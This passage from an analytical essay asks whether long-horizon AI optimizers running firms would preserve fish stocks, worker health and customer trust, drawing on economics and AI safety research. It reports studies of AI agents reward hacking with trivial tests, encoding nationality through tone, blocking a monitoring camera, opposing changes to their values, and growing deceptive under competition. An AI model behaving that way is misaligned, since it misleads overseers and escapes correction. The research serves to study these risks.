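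A moving end date works better. If the AI system draws up a new ten-year plan every January, each plan begins with almost seven years of sustainable fishing before the final rush, so the company never gets to the rush. The plans must cover more than 3.1 years, because shorter ones would begin with the rush.

Developers could also keep the fixed date and credit the system for the fish that remain. In the example, a credit equal to the market price of a caught fish would keep the stock at 50 to the last day. But someone would then have to count and price the fish, and the long-run argument was appealing because it made this unnecessary. Fish are also among the easier stocks to count. To credit its AI system for the packers' remaining health, a company would have to measure that health, which is harder.

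### Replacement, and whose profit counts

Replacement is like an end date that arrives at random. If the system faces a constant yearly risk $q$ of being replaced, its chance of still running after $t$ years is $e^{-qt}$. Multiplying this by the ordinary discount $e^{-dt}$ gives $e^{-(d+q)t}$, which is why the risk simply adds to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent and a replacement risk of 50 percent, or about one replacement every two years, the effective rate is 55 percent, high enough for the company to liquidate the stock in the harvesting example without fishing costs. (If 50 percent is instead the chance that the system is gone within twelve months, the effective rate works out at about 74 percent, with the same result.)

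Two years may be an overestimate. Cotra points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that switched to every new model at that pace would replace its AI system almost five times a year.

All this matters only if the objective excludes what happens after the system stops running, as it does for a system that maximizes the rewards it collects itself. If the objective is the company's profit over thirty years, no matter which system is in charge, then fish left for a successor count in full. The relevant risks are then the company's, such as losing its fishing licence, and the effective rate in the earlier example goes back to 15 percent.

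A short-lived model can serve a long-term objective only if its successor also gives weight to the long term. If a system managing a fishery predicts that the next one will catch all the fish, sparing them only delays the catch, and catching them now may yield more long-run profit. A system whose objective includes profit after its own retirement also has a reason to influence who or what replaces it, which its owners may not want.

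### From short training to long goals

Developers can write down a thirty-year objective, but they can't run thousands of thirty-year trials to train a system on it. They train the system on tasks that last hours or days and rely on it to apply what it has learned to longer ones. Christiano and Ngo, whose debate about measurable goals came up at the start, disagree about what would carry over.

Christiano expects developers to push for longer horizons because the short versions of many tasks are useless. Outside a few businesses such as day trading, nobody needs an AI system that maximizes wealth over the next 100 minutes. Useful work involves preparing for the future and acquiring resources that will help with many later plans, and a system that has learned to do this over months might well do it over decades. If training can cover horizons from one second to one month, which differ by a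 factor of more than a million, the step from one month to two years is comparatively small. Christiano thinks many of the systems that made this step would pursue goals closely related to their short-run ones. For example, a system trained to raise measured profit over a month might go on to maximize it over twenty years.

Ngo doubts that a goal learned on short tasks would carry over neatly to long ones, because the long version is a different task. Reducing reported crime over 10 or 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short version leaves the long-run goal largely unspecified. The many training tasks do all involve a person giving instructions, so Ngo thinks training is more likely to produce a general motivation to follow instructions, which can be about things that are hard to measure. People can also judge a deployed system over years,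 with far more care than they could give to each training example, and the system will not have had practice at fooling those judgments.

Christiano argues that training may not distinguish between following instructions and doing whatever the person who gave them would rate highly. Ratings are a proxy, and a system that pursued them over decades would have reasons to manage what its raters see. Christiano also sees a significant probability that systems will behave well over one year but not indefinitely.

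Neither Christiano nor Ngo offers experimental data. They disagree less about whether AI systems will become farsighted than about what long-term goals those systems would have. On Christiano's account, the fishing company might get the optimizer that the long-run argument describes, which keeps the bay stocked for profit and ignores the seabirds. On Ngo's account, a manager could just ask the system to spare the seabirds. A system could also keep its original target, the month's profit, and pursue it every month with better plans, which would be worse for the fish than either of the other outcomes.

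### How language models choose between now and later

Researchers have begun to measure the time preferences of language models directly, mostly with a method borrowed from psychology. They offer the model a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, vary the amounts and delays, and work out how steeply it discounts later rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) favours this method because it separates preference from planning, effort and attention. The method also produces a one-word answer, which lets researchers alter the model's internal activity and see whether the choice changes.

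Early results suggested that language models were impatient. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested them with amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and every model discounted the future more steeply than people do.

Mazeika and co-authors reported a more consistent pattern in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and found the amount at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the weight on a reward after $t$ months closely followed a hyperbolic curve of the kind that also describes people,

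$$\frac{1}{1 + kt},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and the exponential curve that standard economics recommends fitted them worse. The paper concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on future value.

The shape of a hyperbolic curve isn't enough to support that conclusion. The curve does fall slowly at long delays. If it halves the value of a reward one year away, it leaves 9 percent of the value after ten years, while an exponential curve that halves the value in the first year leaves 0.1 percent. But the shape doesn't determine the discount rate $k$, and a model with a large $k$ gives little weight to rewards even a year away.

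Hyperbolic discounting also makes plans unstable. Suppose an optimizer uses the curve that halves in the first year, and one fish left in the bay becomes 1.3 fish a year later. The fish is worth 1 today and the 1.3 fish are worth 0.65, so the optimizer catches the fish now. For the same choice ten years from now, the values are 0.091 and 0.108, so it plans to spare the fish. But when the ten years are up, the values will be 1 and 0.65 again, and it will catch the fish. An AI system with these preferences could sincerely plan to conserve the bay but keep putting it off.

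Later work casts doubt on whether most models have a stable time preference. *Utility Engineering* excluded from its main analysis any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used larger rewards of about $25, $55 and $85, and found that most models failed a basic check that their willingness to wait reliably rose with the extra payment and fell with the delay. Those that failed included several models that reason at length before answering.

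Some of the apparent impatience may be imitation of people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a researcher asked a model to explain an impatient answer about sums of 20 cents or less. It replied that it had no use for money, had recognized a standard psychology experiment, and had estimated a typical person's discount rate. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but this one is plausible because their training data include a lot of human writing about money and waiting.

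A company can override these habits by stating a discount rate, which a capable model would presumably use. The habits matter more when the company only tells the model to maximize profit, without specifying a date or a discount rate. The model then has to choose a rate itself, and these experiments give little reason to expect it to choose 5 percent.

There is better evidence that models value things as means to an end. Mazeika and co-authors described 20 situations in which each of two starting points led to a good or bad outcome with stated probabilities. Larger models' ratings of the starting points more closely matched the outcomes they were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. An AI would need to value things this way to preserve them for their usefulness, but the experiment involved only two steps, while preserving a fish stock requires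 planning over decades.

### The case for keeping AI systems shortsighted

Developers could make an AI system more farsighted by setting its discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1 and removing the end dates from its objective. If impatience were the only problem, the system would then protect the bay out of self-interest. Many safety researchers would advise against this change, because a longer horizon makes every investment with delayed returns more attractive to the system, including harmful ones.

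Suppose the AI system can spend $100,000 on rest breaks for the packers, which would return $30,000 a year by reducing turnover. It can also spend $100,000 on hiding injuries from safety inspectors, which would return $80,000 a year. Without discounting, the rest breaks pay for themselves after about three years and four months, and the concealment after one year and three months. Any time horizon long enough to make the rest breaks profitable therefore makes the concealment profitable too.

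*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to systems capable enough to escape human control. It argues that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. Testing probably won't reveal this, because an agent that values later results has a reason to behave well during a test if that gets it deployed. The paper proposes that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. This rule would ban the ideal optimizer in the long-run argument, which has unlimited foresight and patience.

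The evidence on whether current models lean this way is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with capability. But the more capable models were also more opposed to people changing the models' values later. These are stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do if it ran a real company.

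Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a training method, MONA, in which the agent maximizes only the reward for its current step. The foresight comes from an overseer, whose estimate of how much the action will help later is part of that reward. The fishing company's AI system might receive the month's profit plus a score from a fisheries biologist who had read its plan. It might still make excellent long-term plans, provided that the biologist could see why they were good. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

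The MONA paper tests its training method on reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass, so its measured reward was high even though its code was bad. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

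Another experiment had the model summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities, and then used that tone to decide on the loans. The agent trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

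MONA doesn't stop cheating that pays off within a single step, and an agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They also cite Ngo's 2020 objection that a system trained myopically may still learn to pursue longer-run aims of its own.

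For the bay, MONA would replace the optimizer's self-interest with the biologist's judgment. One large advantage is that the biologist can also give points for seabirds. But the score must not depend on what later happens to the fish. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan experiment with the results of actually running the next step, the agent went back to conveying nationality through its tone. So if the biologist overestimates the fish stock, the agent has no reason of its own to limit the catch.

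A compromise is to lengthen the horizon a little. In one test of this, an agent in a simple grid world could earn extra reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera that monitored it. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were less reliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task at all, but even with very noisy estimates, there was a range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera. There may be no such range for a fishing company if its fish stocks take years to recover and its AI system could fool an inspector within weeks.

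## Short-term pressure and competition

A developer could give the fishing company's AI system a thirty-year objective, but the company would still have shareholders who watch its quarterly earnings and might have rivals who fish in the same bay. Pressure from either group could lead a farsighted optimizer to harm the packers' health or deplete the fish stock.

### Managers who give up future profit although nobody is fooled

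Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price sacrifice long-run profits even when investors recognize that they are doing so. Many economists had argued that these managers have no reason to do this, because a share price is supposed to reflect all of a company's future profits, so investors would notice the sacrifice and mark the shares down.

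In the model, a firm's natural earnings each year are the sum of a lasting part and temporary luck, and investors can't tell the two apart. The manager can also raise this year's earnings by an amount $b$, for example by cancelling the packers' rest breaks, at a cost of $c(b)$ next year. The first dollar costs $1 + r$ next year, where $r$ is the shareholders' discount rate, and each further dollar costs more. An owner who meant to keep the firm forever would therefore set $b$ at zero. Crucially, the model assumes that investors can't observe $b$.

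The manager will sell a fraction $\pi$ of their own shares at this year's price, or faces a probability $\pi$ of a takeover that forces the sale. Let $w$ be the weight that investors put on this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. The manager then raises $b$ until

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi w}{r}\right).$$

Suppose $r$ is 5 percent, $w$ is 0.2 and $\pi$ is only 0.05. When earnings rise by a dollar, investors expect an extra 20 cents a year forever, so the shares gain $4 in value. The right side of the equation is about 1.33, which means the manager will give up as much as $1.33 next year to report one more dollar now. The manager would therefore cut rest breaks that cost $100,000 and return $130,000 a year later, although the shareholders would gain from any return above $105,000.

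Investors work out how much managers inflate earnings and subtract it, so the share price is correct. But a manager who stopped inflating earnings would be worse off, because investors would still subtract the usual amount. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't subtract anything, but each manager would then have a reason to start inflating them.

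The loss in this model comes from putting the current share price into the manager's objective. Neither impatience nor bad planning explains it, since the shareholders' discount rate stays at 5 percent throughout and the manager knows exactly what the cancelled rest breaks will cost. An AI system told to maximize the share price would face the same incentive, though the company could perhaps weaken it by letting investors audit the system's decisions.

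The model also predicts that the investments that suffer are those investors can't easily identify. Investors can see a new factory, so cutting it wouldn't fool them. But they can't easily distinguish spending that earns customers' loyalty, one of Stein's examples, from ordinary running costs. The same is true of spending on slower shifts. Workers' health and customers' trust are therefore more exposed to this pressure than buildings and boats.

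Stein warned that company accounts would be a poor source of evidence because managers cut the investments that accounts don't show. Injury records are more useful.

### Earnings targets and injuries

Financial analysts publish earnings forecasts for each large American company, and missing one even slightly can lower a company's share price. eBay's shares fell 22 percent when it missed a forecast for the end of 2004 by one cent. A company that meets its forecast exactly, or beats it by a cent or two, is more likely than others to have strained to do so.

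Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. They used workplace reports to the federal safety agency from 2002 to 2011 and linked each workplace to its parent company. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at firms that met or just beat the forecast and 3.69 at the others. After controlling for other differences, the rate was 5 to 15 percent higher at the firms that met or just beat the forecast.

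The researchers looked for two causes, heavier workloads and cuts to safety spending, and found signs of both. Injuries at the firms under pressure rose with output per worker, by about 1 percent for every 10 percent increase. They also rose when the firm cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Neither measure is very precise, because companies don't report what they spend on safety. A firm that just beats its forecast may also have had an unusually busy year, with more work and more accidents, without having chosen to put workers at risk.

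The exceptions make the pressure explanation more convincing. The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at firms with large government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) suggests that managers overlook the costs of injuries when a target is close because those costs are normally indirect and delayed. Each of the three settings makes them harder to ignore. A higher insurance premium for injuries might therefore protect the fishing company's packers even if the AI system's objective ended with the quarter.

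Other researchers have used the same comparison to study wages and pollution. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2021 study in which firms that met or just beat forecasts were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. It also describes a 2022 study in which American firms released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to their forecasts.

However, Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Analysts may both harm and protect workers, since they set the earnings forecast that a company has to beat but can also ask about accidents.

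### What happened when the owners changed

A stronger test follows the same workplaces as their owners' time horizons change. Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. If they take a company off the stock market, its managers no longer have to meet quarterly forecasts.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied American buyouts from 1997 to 2007 in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020). They matched 395 workplaces of 114 publicly traded companies with workplaces of similar size in the same industry, and compared the four years before each buyout with the four years after. Injuries per employee fell by 0.74 to 1.00 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or 11 to 15 percent of their earlier level. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted through at least the fourth.

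Either better safety or worse record-keeping could lower the number of injuries in these reports, so the researchers also checked surprise government inspections. The chance that an inspector found a serious violation fell by 22 to 29 percent. Layoffs don't seem to explain the result either. Employment fell by about 13 percent after buyouts, but mostly at the safer workplaces, and injuries fell less at workplaces that cut jobs.

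Several findings are consistent with the idea that owners' time horizons affect worker safety. Injuries fell more after buyouts of public companies that had been followed by many analysts, had shareholders who traded often, and had accounts that suggested inflated earnings. Buyouts of companies that were already private brought no clear change in injuries, though that sample was small. A former private equity executive said firms sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years in exchange for growth in years four and five, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment."

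In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) concluded from this evidence that the fall in injuries was linked to relief from short-term market pressure. They call any such conclusion speculative in the later version, because firms with many analysts also tend to be large and because buyouts change many things at once. For example, executives described much closer monitoring of operations, which could make a workplace safer whatever the owner's time horizon. Their caution seems right, because the fall in injuries is fairly well established but the owner's horizon is only one plausible reason for it.

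Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mine safety deteriorated sharply when publicly traded firms owned the mines, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. They attribute this partly to shareholders' limited information, as in Stein's model, and partly to private owners' ties to the towns around their mines.

Private equity had very different effects on nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes.

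A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading here because the homes took in healthier patients after they changed hands. The researchers therefore used distance somewhat like a lottery, since patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or within the next 90 days by 11 percent, compared with about 2 percent without the correction for healthier patients.

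Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3 percent less time per patient after the buyouts. But the homes added registered nurses and seem to have kept up the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients.

The same type of owner therefore appears to have made workers safer and patients less safe. The two groups of buyouts probably don't differ enough in horizon to explain this, but their payoffs differ a great deal. When a worker is injured, the owner loses working time, pays for insurance and may be fined. A nursing home loses very little by treating a patient badly, because the government pays about 75 percent of the average home's revenue and earlier research found that patients hardly respond to published quality ratings. Quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare.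 Where neglect doesn't reduce later revenue, the first premise of the long-run argument fails, so a longer horizon wouldn't give the owner a reason to treat patients better.

Competition between nursing homes may change this. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity buyouts increased nurse staffing in competitive local markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. Competition can make good care profitable because patients can choose a rival home nearby.

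### Paying executives for the long term

Buyouts change a company's debts, managers and monitoring as well as its time horizon. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of the horizon. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to reward executives for long-term results, for example with shares that they can't sell for several years. A company where 50.1 percent vote in favour is probably much like one where 49.9 percent do, so comparing the two is close to running a randomized experiment.

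From 1997 to 2012 there were 808 such votes, 65 of them within five points of the threshold. On the day of the vote, shares rose by about 1.1 percent more if the proposal narrowly passed than if it narrowly failed. Operating profit as a share of assets dipped in the year of the vote, but by too little to distinguish from chance. It was 0.9 percentage points higher two to four years later. Spending on research also rose.

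The study used an index that counts a company's strengths in its dealings with employees, customers, the environment and society. Over the second to fourth years, the index rose by 0.63 points, from an average of about 4.5.

| Part of the index | Change after two to four years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Environment | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Society | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Customers | 0.02 | 0.03 |

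Longer horizons helped employees most and the environment somewhat, while the change for customers was indistinguishable from zero. Flammer and Bansal had expected customers to gain little because managers already focus on them. These results agree with the five premises, under which patience protects an attribute only to the extent that the attribute is profitable.

These results have two weaknesses. The votes weren't binding, so a board could ignore them, although long-term pay did rise afterwards. More seriously, the index counts policies and programmes as well as results, so a company could earn a point for a health programme that made nobody healthier, like those in the workplace wellness trials. The study is good evidence that executives with longer horizons invest more in their workers, but weaker evidence that those workers benefit.

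### Patient users of a shared bay

So far the fishing company has had the bay to itself. Now suppose other companies fish there too, and all of them have patient AI systems with excellent foresight. The economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman solved this problem for two countries in *The Great Fish War* (1980), and their method works for any number of users.

Let $k$ be the fish stock at the start of the year, scaled so that it settles at 1 in an unfished bay. If the users leave $R$ in the water, the stock next year is $R^{a}$, where $a$ is a growth exponent between 0 and 1. Each user maximizes the discounted sum of the logarithms of its yearly catches, with discount factor $\gamma$. Because of the logarithm, the first fish of the year matter most to each user.

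Suppose each user expects the others to catch a fixed share of whatever is in the bay. A stock of $k$ is then worth a constant plus $B \ln k$ to that user. Having 1 percent more fish raises this year's catch by 1 percent and next year's stock by $a$ percent, so $B = 1 + a\gamma B$, which gives $B = 1/(1 - a\gamma)$. The user chooses its catch $h$ to maximize $\ln h + a\gamma B \ln R$, and at the best choice

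$$R = \frac{a\gamma}{1 - a\gamma}\, h.$$

With $n$ identical users, $k = nh + R$, and the share of the stock that they leave in the water is

$$\frac{R}{k} = \frac{a\gamma}{n - (n-1)\,a\gamma}.$$

This example uses a growth exponent of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95 a year. With this exponent, the steady stock equals the share that users leave in the water.

| Users | Steady stock | Total yearly catch | Catch per user | Catch per user if all fished as one owner |
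|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 0.026 | 0.050 |

Five equally patient users leave only a third of the fish that one of them alone would leave, and each gets about half of what it could have if they acted together. A single owner would fish the bay this hard only with a discount factor of about 0.31, which means valuing next year's catch 69 percent less than this year's.

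More patience barely helps. If the five users didn't discount the future at all, the stock would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17. A user who spares a fish gives up the whole fish today, but the others catch most of its offspring, so the third premise fails even when the users are patient.

Real fish might do worse than fish in the model, where even a tiny stock grows back so fast that the bay never empties. The same fishing could wipe out a species that needs a minimum population to survive.

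A patient user also does badly against an impatient one. Suppose two companies share the bay and one of them has a discount factor of 0.5. Each year it catches about 2.7 times as much as its patient neighbour, and the stock settles at 0.20. The impatient company's steady catch is 0.115, slightly more than the 0.107 each company would get if both were patient. The patient company's catch falls to 0.042. If the companies with the largest catches are the ones that can buy more boats, impatient companies will gradually take over the bay.

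These results assume that users respond only to the number of fish in the bay. If they can also see one another's catches, patience can help in another way. They can agree to fish as a single owner would, and threaten to return to the competitive rate permanently if anyone cheats. In this example with five users, the threat deters cheating if the discount factor is above about 0.6. Below that, a user values the extra fish from cheating this year more than all the later cooperation. Five farsighted AI systems could therefore manage the bay well if they could monitor one another, but the same ability would let them fix the price of fish. A legal limit, with lasting shares in the catch, can protect the bay as well without relying on threats.

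### Which optimizers survive

AI systems that protect what people care about may lose ground to systems that don't. In a 2021 online discussion, AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that fairly shortsighted systems seeking only more power could quickly overtake systems with other values while AI is spreading through the economy.

Critch's scenario starts with companies whose boards hand most decisions to an AI chief executive. At first the AI checks regularly that its decisions are what the board wants. These checks take time, and companies that skip them move faster, so each board tells its AI to check less often. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. Companies drift towards producing as much as they can and eventually use up resources that people need to live.

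Christiano replied that a system with good values doesn't have to behave differently from a pure accumulator during the competition, because it can invest just as much and afterwards spend the proceeds on what its owners want. Citing an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano held that preserving human values reduces efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. Christiano also objected that an AI chief executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is simply misaligned. On this view, the individual systems are at fault, and competition explains why people give them so much freedom.

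Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but said the danger lies in the early period. Shulman doubted that the early period would go as Critch feared. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Shulman thought the leading governments were few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept a substantial cost while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman also argued that honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders if the race was about to kill everyone, including them. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

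Much of this disagreement depends on whether good values impose a cost once or every year. Suppose two companies can both grow at 10 percent a year. If one pays a single cost of 1 percent of its wealth, it stays 1 percent behind. If checks on its decisions instead slow its growth to 9 percent, its rival is about 10 percent larger after ten years and two and a half times as large after a century. Christiano's argument is strong for one-time costs, but Critch's boards face a recurring cost because they pay for the checks on every decision.

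Christiano's reply also works better for values than for attributes such as worker health. A company can postpone spending on parks or medicine until it has won, but if it wears out its packers' backs while competing, no later spending will fully restore them or bring back an extinct seabird. A system could therefore keep all its good intentions and still be unable to act on some of them once the competition is over.

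The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a simplified version of the survival question in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), asking which investors keep their wealth in the long run. They assumed complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, survival depends only on discount factors and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

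If two investors have equally accurate beliefs, the more patient one ends up with almost everything. In the simplest case, where each investor's utility is the logarithm of consumption, the ratio of their consumption is multiplied each year by the ratio of their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.85, the patient investor's consumption relative to the other's triples in ten years and grows about 260-fold in fifty. This happens because the impatient investor voluntarily sells claims on the future to consume more now.

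Accurate beliefs can matter more than patience. Suppose two investors bet every year on a fair coin. The first has a discount factor of 0.95 but believes that heads comes up 60 percent of the time. The second has a discount factor of 0.94 and knows that the coin is fair. The second investor wins in the long run because the first loses more through bad bets than it gains by saving more. Planning ability and a long objective horizon therefore both matter for survival.

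This result offers some hope that markets would favour farsighted AI systems, but it depends on demanding conditions. Blume and Easley showed that it can fail when markets are incomplete. The shared bay is an example of a missing market, since nobody can own the fish they leave in the water, and the impatient company had the larger catch there. The model also assumes that property rights are secure, while Critch and Christiano both expect much of the harm to come from conflicts in which those rights are not secure.

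A system that reinvests everything and consumes nothing is extremely patient in Blume and Easley's sense, although Critch calls the dangerous systems shortsighted. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such a system to fail. Complete markets favour those who save, whether they save to look after people or only to own more. A company that cares about its packers can survive beside such a system only if it saves just as much and caring does not slow its growth.

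### Experiments with competing AI models

Researchers have started to test directly how competition affects AI models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, running for election and posting on social media. Another language model played the audience and judged competing versions of each message, and the researchers then trained the two models on the winning versions.

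The models became more persuasive but less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the headline results, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

The experiment fits the worry about competition, but it provides little evidence about farsighted competitors. Each contest ended when the audience made its choice, so no customer could receive the product, find out that the description was false and refuse to buy again. The seller therefore had nothing to gain from honesty, like Klein and Leffler's company when shoppers never notice a swap. A longer version, in which the same customers returned and shared their experiences, would better test the long-run argument.

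In experiments on shared resources, how much agents take now affects how much they can take later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

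The five agents sharing the lake can take a total of 50 tons of fish a month forever, which is 10 tons each. Each agent would get 120 tons over a year this way, but only 20 tons if the group emptied the lake in the first month. Even a fairly impatient group should therefore have preserved the fish. All but the strongest of the 15 models tested failed to preserve them, and the best survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

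Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to the models' poor foresight about how their catches would affect the group later. When the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did, the fish lasted much longer. Communication also helped. These models are now more than two years old and far weaker than current ones, so the collapse rates are out of date. The cause is still relevant, because better planning alone should fix some of these failures.

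A 2025 replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues confirmed that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, strong models also led weaker ones to fish more carefully, which is more encouraging than the example with one impatient company.

Better reasoning doesn't always produce more cooperation, though. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from what the others gave. Players could also pay to reward contributors or punish those who gave nothing. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high throughout. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less and often took advantage of the others.

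The two results are compatible because the games reward foresight differently. In GovSim, planning ahead helps an agent avoid a collapse of the lake that would hurt everyone, itself included. In the contribution game, an agent that reasons carefully about its own payoff will leave the contributions to others. The shared bay contains both incentives, so five perfect planners would stop short of emptying it but still leave far too few fish. The cooperative models may have done better than that because they had learned fairness from human writing, not because they had calculated that fairness would increase their own payoffs. Training them harder to maximize profit could weaken that habit.

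## When the return can be had without the attribute

Even if the fishing company had no rivals or impatient shareholders, and its AI system gave profit a century from now the same weight as profit today, the system would value shoppers' trust only for the sales it brings. If it found a more profitable way to get those sales, it would have no reason to preserve the trust. The fourth premise of the long-run argument is that no such way exists.

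Suppose that real trust costs the company 5 a year, mostly for better fish and honest labels, and brings in 8. A false certificate and some paid reviews cost 1 and bring in 7, because a few shoppers see through them. Real trust then earns 3 a year and the appearance of trust earns 6, so a profit maximizer chooses the appearance. In general, if route $j$ brings in $r_j$ a year and costs $c_j$, the optimizer keeps the real attribute only when

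$$r_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{real}} \ge r_j - c_j$$

for every other route $j$ it can find.

This condition doesn't depend on the discount rate, $d$. If both incomes last forever, real trust is worth $3/d$ and the appearance $6/d$, so the appearance is worth twice as much however patient the company is. Patience favors real trust only if the appearance eventually fails, as it did when shoppers noticed the cheap fish.

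A more capable optimizer has more routes, and each new one can only make the condition harder to meet. But capability can also make the real attribute cheaper to provide. If a quick genetic test of every fillet cut the cost of real trust from 5 to 1.5, real trust would earn 6.5 and be the most profitable route. The outcome depends on whether the optimizer gets better at providing the attribute or at getting the return without it.

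Workers can be replaced, as customer trust can. Under convict leasing, employers could replace prisoners with new ones, and a fish packer can be replaced by a machine that packs fish for less than the packer's wage.

### An agent that trades only while trading pays

Several writers have argued that powerful AI systems would cooperate with people because trade is profitable, or would leave people alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to test both claims.

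The model divides the universe into regions. An agent's utility is the sum of $U_i(s_i)$ over all regions, where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state. The agent uses resources to act in each region, and some actions produce more resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that produces new resources in a region without permanently using up any others, much as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that was used to make it.

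Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without resources from a region to which it is indifferent. If a cheap lunch in that region would supply what the agent needs to do better than $u$, then every optimal strategy extracts resources there. This is because a strategy that extracts nothing scores at most $u$ elsewhere, and the agent doesn't care what happens to the region itself. A further theorem covers an agent that does care. It still extracts resources whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than $\Delta u$, the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region.

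The agent will leave people's region alone only if extracting resources there doesn't yield more than it uses, the resources are of too little use elsewhere, or the agent cares about the region enough to forgo them. Richer regions elsewhere don't protect it, because the agent can exploit those too. The agent will trade with people for resources only while that yields more than taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

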